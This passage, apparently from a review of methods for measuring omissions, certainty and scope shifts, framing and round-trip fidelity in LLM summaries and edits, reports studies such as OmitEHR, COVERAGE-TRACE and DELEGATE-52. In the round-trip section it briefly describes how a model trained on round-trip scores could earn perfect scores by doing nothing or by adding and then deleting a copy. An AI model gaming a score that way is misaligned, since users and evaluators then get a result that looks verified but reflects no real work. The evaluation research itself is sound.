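The test used Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 admissions. In a blinded review, two clinicians assessed the ten highest-ranked candidates per summary from OmitEHR and from a full LLM pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. Both pipelines used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check coverage.

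| Result | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Omissions that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 (5.64 per summary) | 83 (3.32 per summary) |
| Omissions that both clinicians confirmed | 71 (2.84 per summary) | 17 (0.68 per summary) |

OmitEHR had no advantage over the LLM pipeline when only the top candidate counted. At least one clinician confirmed OmitEHR's top candidate for 12 of the 25 summaries, compared with 13 for the pipeline. OmitEHR's lower-ranked candidates were much better than the pipeline's.

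OmitEHR's mistakes were more often about importance than coverage. At least one clinician rejected 179 of its candidate omissions. Clinicians judged 146 of these unimportant and 66 already covered by the summary, with some rejected for both reasons.

The clinicians may have confirmed too many candidates, because each candidate came with an LLM-written explanation of its medical context and the researchers did not mix in sentences known not to be omissions. This is a reason to doubt the exact numbers, but it probably matters less for the comparison between the two pipelines, since their candidates were presented the same way.

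The review also cannot show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find out, clinicians would have to read each full record, about 580 sentences per admission. OmitEHR probably missed some because it checks at most 100 sentences per record. GPT-5-mini labeled about 220 sentences in each test record as important, and the top 100 contained 52% of a record's important sentences on average. Many notes repeat the same information, so the share of distinct facts that the system never checked may be smaller than 48%.

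### Changing the source to test coverage

The methods so far test coverage by looking for the fact in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change the fact in the source instead. They keep the summary fixed and measure how much the change lowers the probability that a language model assigns to it:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, X is the original source, and X′ is the source with one fact replaced. ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, given the source. A large Δ suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a value near zero suggests that the summary omits it.

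Suppose the pharmacy notice now gives the refund deadline as 30 July instead of 30 June. A summary that states "30 June" becomes less probable. If its ℓ falls from −1.2 to −1.5, Δ is 0.3. A summary that leaves out the deadline should have almost the same probability as before. Because the result may depend on the replacement, the full method averages Δ over up to three replacements.

The researchers tested it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were nearly identical, except that only one in each pair covered the chosen fact. For example, one summary stated that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, while the other had "a large share". To test this pair, the researchers changed the fraction in the source to two thirds, one half and one third.

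COVERAGE-TRACE had an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 with four language models. The best of the other methods, an entailment model that checked whether the summary supported the fact, scored 0.640. Several of the other methods were the researchers' approximations of published systems, so the comparison does not show that COVERAGE-TRACE would beat the originals. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction errors, but excluding them changed the results very little.

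Control tests showed that the score depends on changing the right passage. The AUROC was 0.713–0.779 with a single replacement per fact, but fell to 0.533–0.553 with replacements intended for other pairs. Deleting an unrelated passage gave 0.493–0.527, which is close to chance. Deleting the fact itself worked about as well as replacing it.

However, the score depends on wording. If "dizziness" in the notice were changed to "light-headedness", a summary that had copied "dizziness" would become less probable even though it still covered the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of harmless rewording and subtracted it from the score. The AUROC then fell to 0.591–0.624, no better than the entailment model. Much of the method's apparent advantage may therefore come from wording that the source and summary share, and the method could easily misclassify a good paraphrase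 as an omission.

COVERAGE-TRACE also requires token probabilities, which many commercial LLMs do not provide. It does not measure how important each fact is, so someone must first choose the facts to test.

### Whose judgment of importance counts

Importance depends on who will use the summary. A patient needs the warning in the pharmacy notice, while the pharmacy's accountant may care more about when refunds end. Each standard of importance is likely to underrate certain facts:

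| Method | Standard of importance | Facts it may underrate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid method | How many people included the fact | Important facts that few of the writers noticed |
| Dejl and colleagues | Relevance to the user's question | Facts the user did not know to ask about |
| MED-OMIT | Effect on a simulated diagnosis | Facts that affect care but not the diagnosis |
| CARE | An LLM's judgment, set against labels based on one human summary | Facts that the summary's writer left out |
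| OmitEHR | What clinicians included in the past | Facts that clinicians habitually leave out |

Even experts in the same field disagree about what counts as an omission. On summaries of doctor–patient conversations, CARE's thresholds met the 15% limit when measured against GPT-5's labels. CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to another's. The sample had only 15 documents, so these figures are imprecise, but they show that the guarantee holds only for the definition of importance used for the labels. In the OmitEHR review, the two clinicians disagreed about whether 70 of the 250 candidates were omissions.

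Learning from past summaries also risks repeating their omissions. If clinicians rarely mentioned in their summaries that a patient lives alone, OmitEHR's model would learn to give such sentences low scores, and they would seldom reach the top 100. An AI summary could then omit the fact without being flagged, even for a patient who needed help at home. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may not contain everything important. Their review could not reveal this kind of gap, because its clinicians judged only sentences that had already ranked highly.

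The other medical detectors might not do better. CARE's labels would probably reflect the same habit because they are based on a clinician's summary. MED-OMIT does not use past summaries, but living alone would rarely change a diagnosis, so it would probably deduct only 0.1 points for the omission. Testers could find such gaps by asking people to read some complete records and list the facts they need before seeing any AI summary or flags. Those readers should include people who rely on the summaries, such as the patient's family doctor, not only specialists who write similar ones.

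## Measuring changes in certainty, scope and emphasis

An output can keep every name and number in its source and still mislead. Suppose the pharmacy's notice said "Some tablets in batch 217 contain 20 mg of the drug, which may cause dizziness", and an AI system changed "may cause" to "causes". A customer who took a tablet and felt fine could conclude that it had the normal dose, and keep taking tablets from the batch. The original wording doesn't support that conclusion, because people could often take the higher dose without it causing dizziness.

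### Certainty

Belem and colleagues start from c(x), the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source s and an output o, the change is

δ = c(o) − c(s)

Certainty distortion is the share of outputs for which δ is not zero. It is the sum of the upward share, where δ is positive, and the downward share, where δ is negative. If 30 of 100 paraphrases sound more certain than their sources and 20 sound less certain, the distortion is 50%, with 1.5 upward shifts for each downward one. Averaging δ would obscure most of this distortion because the upward and downward shifts largely cancel out.

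Older classifiers estimate c(x) for one text at a time. Belem and colleagues found that these classifiers scored nearly every text high, so they could not separate moderately certain texts from very certain ones. The LLM judge described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini, instead compares the two texts directly. If its answers for the two orders of the texts agree on the direction of a shift but not its size, the smaller shift counts. The distortion rate counts slight and clear shifts equally.

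To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate pairs from a set of 240. The raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. On average, one person's ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34 with the mean of the others' ratings. The judge's tau was 0.47, so it predicted the consensus better than a typical individual.

A judge can match the average reader well even when readers disagree, because averaging removes much of the noise. If one rater has a reliability of 0.25, the standard formula gives the average of ten raters a reliability of 0.77. But for a single sentence, the judge's verdict is a poor guide to what any particular reader will notice. The correlation also measures only how well the judge ranks the pairs, not whether it reports shifts at the right rate. A judge that reported slight shifts where most people saw none could have a similar correlation and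 a much higher distortion rate. The percentages below are therefore less reliable than the comparisons between models and between directions. Random disagreement would produce about as many downward shifts as upward ones.

The main test used 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five LLMs paraphrased all of them, rewrote the findings as if for The New York Times, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The first five columns of figures give the percentage of outputs with a shift in certainty, and the last two give the ratio of upward to downward shifts.

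| Model | Average | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Up/down, findings | Up/down, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 30.0 | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
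| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Some of these increases could occur without bias, because heavily hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it. But very certain sentences have more room to lose it, and the researchers compared equal numbers of each. On the scientific findings, four of the models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sources, while the models lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

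News rewriting had the highest rates, partly because Claude and Gemini adopted journalists' phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". Journalists' habits don't explain the whole effect, because the judge found a shift in only 23.9% of cases when it compared the same findings with real news reports. The comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information and did not have the same instructions.

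Larger models did not reliably do better. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 55.7%, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 had a rate of 46.1%, slightly above the nano version. Rates were lower for whole documents. In rewrites and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, and upward shifts were 3–11 times as common as downward ones. For whole documents, the judge first had to find the matching claim in the output, a step the researchers have not validated with human raters.

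Each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion appeared in the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, distortion toward greater certainty kept growing, rising from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, which may have given the models more to remove at each step. Five steps may be too few to show the end result, since chains of 100 steps can converge toward moderate certainty.

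When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty brought upward and downward shifts close to balance. Because opposite shifts cancel out in the average, a developer who looked only at the average change could miss that about 40% of the outputs still differed from their sources.

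Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, increased distortion by 9–20%, mostly by adding upward shifts. Random word choice therefore does not explain the results.

Another method tracks individual hedging words and does not need a judge's overall impression. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) compiled 91 phrases and sorted them into five levels, from "no evidence of" through "likely", "possible" and "unclear" to "rule out". "Rule out" marks a condition that doctors still have to check. A program found 9,184 pairs of a phrase and a condition, such as "possible" and "pneumonia", in 1,200 clinical documents. The researchers then checked whether an LLM's version of each document kept the condition and its level.

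Three LLMs summarized the documents for clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When the output still mentioned a condition, its level of certainty was unchanged in only 34–46% of cases. In 38–45%, the LLM dropped the hedging phrase and stated the condition as definite. BERTScore was around 82% throughout, so it did not reveal these changes. Explicitly instructing the LLMs to preserve uncertainty raised the share of unchanged levels by 7–19 percentage points, to 63% at best. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right level 78% of the time, so an inability to recognize hedges does not fully explain the failure.

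These rates of lost uncertainty are much higher than Belem and colleagues' rates for radiology sentences. The tasks differ, but the word list may also contribute to the gap. A rewrite for patients might replace "possible pneumonia" with "there's a chance you have pneumonia", and a method that relies on listed phrases could miss the new hedge and count the uncertainty as lost. Reviewers also judged only 82% of a sample of extracted pairs correct.

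### Scope

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measure scope by grammar. They count a text's conclusions as generalized if it states a result in any of three ways:

- As a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- In the present tense, as when "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats becomes "does not significantly increase" them.
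- As a recommendation, as when a finding about a diet becomes advice to consider that diet.

In one of their examples, the source reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B omitted the doses and the time limit and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

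Two researchers coded the texts. A third recoded 100 texts without knowing which came from LLMs, and agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.79–0.95. People agree far more about grammar than about how certain a sentence sounds, but grammar is only a proxy for scope. A summary that dropped the doses and the 26 weeks but stayed in the past tense would count as restricted, and the evidence fully justifies some present-tense statements. The study judged only whether a generalization went beyond the source, not whether it was justified.

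Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten LLMs on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, collecting 4,900 summaries. For the 100 medical abstracts, the table shows the percentage of summaries with generalized conclusions. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had such conclusions. With the accuracy prompt, the models were told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
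|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the study. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may itself have caused the increase, but they did not test this.

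Llama's results suggest that certainty and scope need separate measures. Llama broadened conclusions more than any other model here, but in Belem and colleagues' test it raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often.

Totals can hide errors in scope too. Claude 2's summaries of all 200 abstracts contained 105 generalized conclusions, close to the 108 in the abstracts. But the model had broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13 others. Finding these 23 changes requires comparing each summary with its own abstract.

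For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. This comparison produced the odds ratio of 4.85 mentioned earlier. If 40% of the expert summaries had generalized conclusions, that ratio would imply 76% for the LLMs, which is about twice as often, not five times. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized, but the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more.

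In one study, setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 instead of 0.7 lowered the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. In another, greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0, increased certainty distortion. The studies measured different shifts, largely in different models, so a low temperature isn't a dependable remedy for both problems.

The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates may not hold for current ones. The closest newer work, *Generics in science communication* (2026), is not a replication, but it found that LLMs rated generics and other scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. LLMs may therefore overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are.

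### Stance, framing and emphasis

Stance is the position a text takes on a question. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM write a short argument for one of five assigned positions on a proposition, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In a separate call, the same LLM read the argument and chose the position it expressed. Repeating this 100 times per position gives a five-by-five table of probabilities, and the diagonal shows the probability that the chosen position matches the assigned one. For GPT-5.4, the diagonal values were 0.996, 0.147, 0.703, 0.136 and 0.982. Their average, called the stance preservation rate, was 0.593, compared with 0.2 for random choice.

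With the standard prompt, none of nine LLMs achieved a rate above 0.7 on 112 debate topics. GPT-5.4 mainly erred by turning moderate positions into strong ones, as its low values for "agree" and "disagree" suggest. Telling it to review its work as an impartial third party, with more reasoning, raised its rate to 0.775.

These figures combine errors in writing with errors in reading. To separate them, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon AI. They judged that all 20 arguments assigned the "agree" position expressed disagreement, so the writing step had reversed the position. For "disagree", the LLM reader classified arguments as strong disagreement where most people saw only ordinary disagreement, so part of the measured drift came from the LLM reader. The method also starts from an assigned position instead of a source text, so its rates don't apply directly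 to summaries or edits.

Framing is the choice of what to stress and how to word it, which leads readers toward one interpretation of the facts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of two summaries of an article about mislabeled meat in South Africa, both of which can be compatible with the facts. The human-written summary lists the animals and attributes the finding to a study. The system's summary begins with the statement that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

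Three LLMs voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed. A linguistics expert labeled 320 of them, consulting a second expert when in doubt, and agreed with the vote at a kappa of 0.62. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the LLMs had called framed and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the LLMs call a share p of a system's summaries framed, the estimated framing rate is

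0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

About 53% of the human writers' summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of their summaries of health and science. Many of the larger models had higher rates. The correction assumes that the voting LLMs make the same mistakes on every system's summaries. It also keeps every estimate between 16.3% and 77.8%, so a system that never frames anything would still get an estimate of at least 16.3%. The label describes only the summary, so a summary that faithfully repeats the article's own framing can count as framed.

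The comparison of tone described earlier avoids that problem because it includes the source. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the tone changed in 14.5–16% of summaries for most models and 34.5% for the small model Phi-3-mini. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. But the comparison uses only three categories (positive, neutral and negative), so a summary that turned mild criticism into harsh criticism would count as unchanged.

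Embeddings and word counts can detect smaller shifts, but they make it harder to tell what has changed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of 86 essays from 2021 about self-driving cars with revisions by three LLMs, which were given the same first drafts and expert feedback. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings short distances in many directions, while the LLMs' revisions moved them much further and in a shared direction, even when the LLMs were told to correct only the grammar.

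The researchers also compared word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they share no words. Human revisions mostly scored 0.2–0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.48 for general revisions. The researchers then counted positive and negative words using a dictionary of emotional words. LLM revisions contained 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative words than the drafts, while the students' revisions typically changed these counts by less than 5%.

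These measures show that the LLMs rewrote far more than the students did, but they don't show how often the meaning changed. New vocabulary can move an embedding without changing any claim. Conversely, replacing "may" in the 70-word pharmacy notice with a word used nowhere else in it would give a divergence of only 0.014. The evidence about meaning comes from examples. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the argument. It also deleted "perhaps".

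Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to an LLM. An LLM judge classified the essays' stances. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy LLM users than among people without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the LLM. People with no strong opinion may have relied on it more, so the LLM may not have caused the whole difference. The study also had no earlier drafts to show what each person would have argued without the LLM.

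*Voice Under Revision* (2026) measures how LLM rewriting changes the narrator's perspective in personal stories. It counts five kinds of stance marker before and after rewriting, and expresses each change as Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. The rewritten stories had more language that looked back on events and fewer causal connectives (words such as "because"), even when the prompt asked the LLM to preserve the writer's voice.

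### What a claim-by-claim check can register

A claim checker tests whether the source supports each claim in the output, so it can detect claims that are stronger than the source but not ones that are weaker. If "may cause dizziness" becomes "causes dizziness", a strict checker should reject the new claim. But if a promise that the pharmacy will refund returned tablets becomes a statement that it may refund them, the new claim passes because the source supports it, even though the change could discourage customers from returning the tablets.

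| Shift | Example from the pharmacy notice | Can a claim check register it? |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | "may cause" becomes "causes" | Yes, if the checker treats the hedge as part of the claim |
| Less certain | "will refund" becomes "may refund" | No, the source supports the weaker claim |
| Broader wording | "some tablets" becomes "all tablets" | Yes |
| Broader by omission | The summary leaves out that the recall covers only batch 217 | No, each remaining claim is correct |
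| Loaded wording | The recall becomes a "scandal" | Only if the checker treats the loaded word as a claim |
| Emphasis | The refund comes first and the warning last | No |

Checking the source's claims against the output would catch the weakened promise and the missing batch number, but not the loaded wording or the change of order. A generic statement such as "The tablets contain 20 mg" is also hard to check, because it could refer to some or all of the tablets, and a lenient checker may accept it.

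LLM judges often miss even the shifts that a checker can detect. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four LLMs judged whether each altered passage preserved the source's meaning, so every approval was an error. They then did the same for a version in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything except the altered sentence, first without and then with a checklist that mentioned certainty, frequency and scope.

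| Judge | Approved, only the planted change | Approved, rest reworded | Approved, reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges sometimes flagged the change but accepted it anyway. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but called the same change "minor" and accepted it when the rest of the passage was also reworded. Tests that plant an error in otherwise untouched text may therefore overestimate how well judges detect certainty and scope errors in real rewrites, where most of the wording differs.

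The checklist's benefit is less clear than it appears from the table. A review of 24 reworded passages found possible further changes of meaning in 20, so the judges may have rejected some passages for reasons other than the planted edit. Kaliutau also didn't test how many full paraphrases the checklist would reject when the meaning was preserved. Users need to know this because a judge that rejected every rewrite would score 0% in the last column.

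## Round-trip tests

In a round-trip test, a system transforms a text and then reverses the transformation, and the tester compares the returned text with the source. For example, a system could translate the pharmacy notice into Finnish and back into English. If the returned notice says that refunds end on 30 July, at least one translation went wrong.

Round trips are attractive because nobody has to write a reference answer. Checking the Finnish directly requires a good human translation or a judge who reads Finnish well, but after a round trip, the judge only has to compare two English texts. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses round trips to test more than 50 LLMs in 29 languages, including Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha. Human translations are scarce for such languages, and LLM judges are least reliable in them.

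The method also works for edits. To check directly whether an LLM has correctly grouped a list of expenses by category, a tester needs a correctly grouped list. Without one, the tester can have the LLM put the grouped expenses back in date order and compare the result with the original list.

### The dispute over translation

Researchers have used round trips to check translations since at least 1970, but many specialists in machine translation distrusted them. Recent papers still cite the objections in Somers's *Round-trip Translation* (2005). According to *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (Aiken and Park, 2010), Somers ran four sets of about 100 sentences through five free online services and scored the results with automatic measures. He found that a high score for the returned text did not predict a good outward translation. The service with the best outward translations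 came fourth or fifth when he ranked the services by their returned texts.

Aiken and Park suspected that the automatic measures were at fault, so they used a human rater. Google Translate translated ten English passages into Korean and back. It also translated a human-written Korean version of each passage into English. A native English speaker then rated how understandable the resulting texts were, from 0 to 100. The round trips averaged 75.5 and the one-way translations averaged 76.0, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.65.

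This result does not answer Somers's objection. The one-way translations went from Korean to English, the same direction as the return leg of the round trip, so the correlation does not show how good Google's translations into Korean were. The rater also judged whether the English made sense, not whether it matched the source, so a clear sentence with the wrong number could have scored well.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, instead blame the early failures on copying by statistical systems, which came before neural networks. If a system has no translation for an English word and copies it into the Korean output, the word returns unchanged in the translation back to English. The returned text then matches the source in the place where the translation failed. Aiken and Park thought the services Somers tested used hand-written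 rules, not statistics, but rule-based systems can copy unknown words too.

Neural systems lack this copying mechanism, and Zhuo and colleagues found that round-trip results could predict the scores of these systems' outward translations. Adding those results also improved a model that estimates translation quality.

Round trips have since become a way to rank LLMs. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had an LLM judge deduct 1 point for a minor error in the returned text, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it scored at least 80. The pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, compared with −0.09 for a multilingual mathematics test.

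The 0.94 correlation comes from only six models, and with so few it means that the two rankings differed in the order of one adjacent pair. LMArena users vote for the answer they prefer, and few of them are comparing a translation with its source. The result suggests that round trips measure general skill in a language, but it does not show that they detect factual errors in individual translations.

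Skorobogat and colleagues also tested the traditional objections to round trips. They wrote 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words, sudden changes of formality and other difficulties, and translated each through eight sequences of languages. The average pass rate was 41%, compared with 53% on their main test, but the models ranked in much the same order. They conclude that round trips remain informative on difficult text. However, both rankings come from round trips, so an error that the method cannot detect would affect neither. Only a comparison with human judgments of the intermediate translations could show whether the rankings miss such errors.

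The other half of *M-GATE* points to one such fault. It tested whether models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using examples that linguists wrote as likely to fool LLMs. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models tended to accept the ungrammatical sentences. Some models that translated competently scored close to chance. A model that overlooks a wrong Finnish case ending could write one when translating into Finnish and still translate the sentence back correctly.

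### What a perfect return shows

If a round trip reproduces the source exactly, and the return step had no other information about the source, then by the data processing inequality the intermediate text kept enough information for that system to recover the source. The intermediate text may still be inaccurate.

A round-trip test can miss an error that the return translation reverses. Suppose a letter states that Anna lent Ben £500, and a system swaps the two names whenever it translates. In the French version, Ben lent Anna the money. The system swaps the names again when it translates the letter back, so the English matches the original word for word. The test gives a perfect score, even though a French reader would think Anna owes the money.

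Less extreme errors can cancel out too. A system that uses 2 pounds per kilogram converts 150 pounds to 75 kg instead of 68 kg, then converts 75 kg back to 150 pounds. Random errors rarely cancel, because the second would have to undo the first exactly. Systematic errors are more likely to cancel, especially when the same model performs both steps.

A system can also get a perfect score by doing nothing. If it ignores an instruction to group the expenses by category, the list is still in date order when the second instruction arrives. It could also add a grouped copy below the original list, then delete the copy in the return step. Training a model on round-trip scores alone would reward both tricks.

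A third problem is that the model translating a text back can repair errors using what it learned in training. Suppose the Finnish version of the pharmacy notice loses the "not" in "Patients should not take tablets from the batch". The model could restore the word because recall notices do not advise people to take the recalled product. The English would then match the original, and the test would miss a dangerous error in the Finnish. A model can also repair a well-known text by recalling it from training, so testers prefer new, private or obscure texts.

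A poor return is also hard to interpret, because it does not show which step failed. The Finnish could be correct and the translation back into English faulty. If 81% of the facts return intact, each step may have kept 90%, or one may have kept 81% and the other everything. Unless the second step cancelled or repaired errors from the first, the intermediate text kept at least 81%, so the score is a lower bound for the first step. The uncertainty grows with the number of steps. The main test by Skorobogat and colleagues sends each text through four languages before it returns to English, so a failure could come from any of the five translations.

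Using a different system for the return trip makes some of these faults easier to detect. For example, a second translator probably wouldn't swap Anna and Ben back. But the second system adds its own errors and can still fill gaps from general knowledge. A tester who needs to know whether the Finnish is right should therefore have a Finnish reader check a sample.

Round trips suit translations, changes of format and edits with a clear inverse, but not summaries, which omit material by design.

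### Documents and code

Round trips are useful for code because a computer can check the result. An LLM can describe a program in words and then write a new program from the description. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so differences in style don't matter. The test doesn't show that the description is useful to a person, since the easiest description to turn back into a program would be a line-by-line paraphrase of the code.

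*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies the method to ordinary working documents. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 domains, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, music notation and crystallography. It has 310 environments, about six per domain. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually 5 to 10 reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files.

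One accounting environment uses the ledger of a non-profit organization. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge the files back into one, in date order. The LLM receives each instruction in a new session, so it has no access to the original when it reverses the edit.

Some edits can be reversed only if extra information is saved. Reordering a report's sections destroys the original order, so the instruction also requires the LLM to save that order in a separate file. Laban and colleagues excluded edits that only add text, because deleting the addition would be too easy. They also excluded vague requests such as "improve the writing style", which have no single inverse.

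The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Most environments have fewer than ten edits, so some edits repeat. After k interactions, the reconstruction score is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1. The results below give it as a percentage.

Each domain has its own program to calculate similarity. The program first splits both documents into structured parts, which for a recipe are the ingredients with their quantities, the steps and the tips. The ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg or listing the ingredients in another order does not. The researchers checked each program by deleting parts of a document. If they removed K of its N parts, the score had to be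 no higher than 1 − K/N, so removing three of ten ledger entries had to lower it to 0.7 or less.

### Results after 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 LLMs. The table shows six of them. A large failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
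| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The first round trip did not reliably predict the final score. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. If every round trip had preserved the same share as the first, Kimi would have finished at 39 and GPT-5 at 41.

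The losses slowed partly because edits repeated, and new kinds of edit caused most of the loss. In a separate test on one environment per domain, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single edit ten times and at 66.9 when the edits varied. Repetition did not stop the losses, however, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 when the main test was extended to 100 interactions.

Results varied greatly by domain. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 interactions, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. In a smaller analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 preserved documents with repeated structures and many numbers better than ordinary prose. Edits that reorganized a whole document, such as by splitting and merging files, were harder than local changes.

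### Large failures and hidden errors

A few large failures caused 81–97% of all the points lost, depending on the model, rather than the steady decline that the averages suggest. For GPT-5.4, these failures lowered the score by an average of 26.4 points per run, or about 48 points in each of the 55.2% of runs that had one. Smaller losses came to about 6 points per run. A user could therefore see several edits go well and then lose a large part of the document in the next one, so checking only the first few edits is not a reliable safeguard.

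The figures also suggest that scores sometimes recovered. GPT-5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but its final score was only 28.5 points below 100. Some round trips must have raised the score, perhaps because the model fixed a formatting mistake that had stopped the program from reading part of the document. Laban and colleagues assume that a later step will rarely undo an earlier error, and the difference of about 4 points suggests that this is mostly true.

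To separate deletion from corruption, the researchers counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries. The share of elements missing counts as deletion, and the rest of the drop in score counts as corruption. Suppose a recipe returns with nine of its ten ingredients and a score of 0.7 out of 1. The total loss is 0.3, of which 0.1 is deletion and 0.2 is corruption.

In the 38 domains where this count made sense, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Corruption is the harder problem for users because a ledger with altered amounts looks normal, whereas one missing half its entries is noticeably short.

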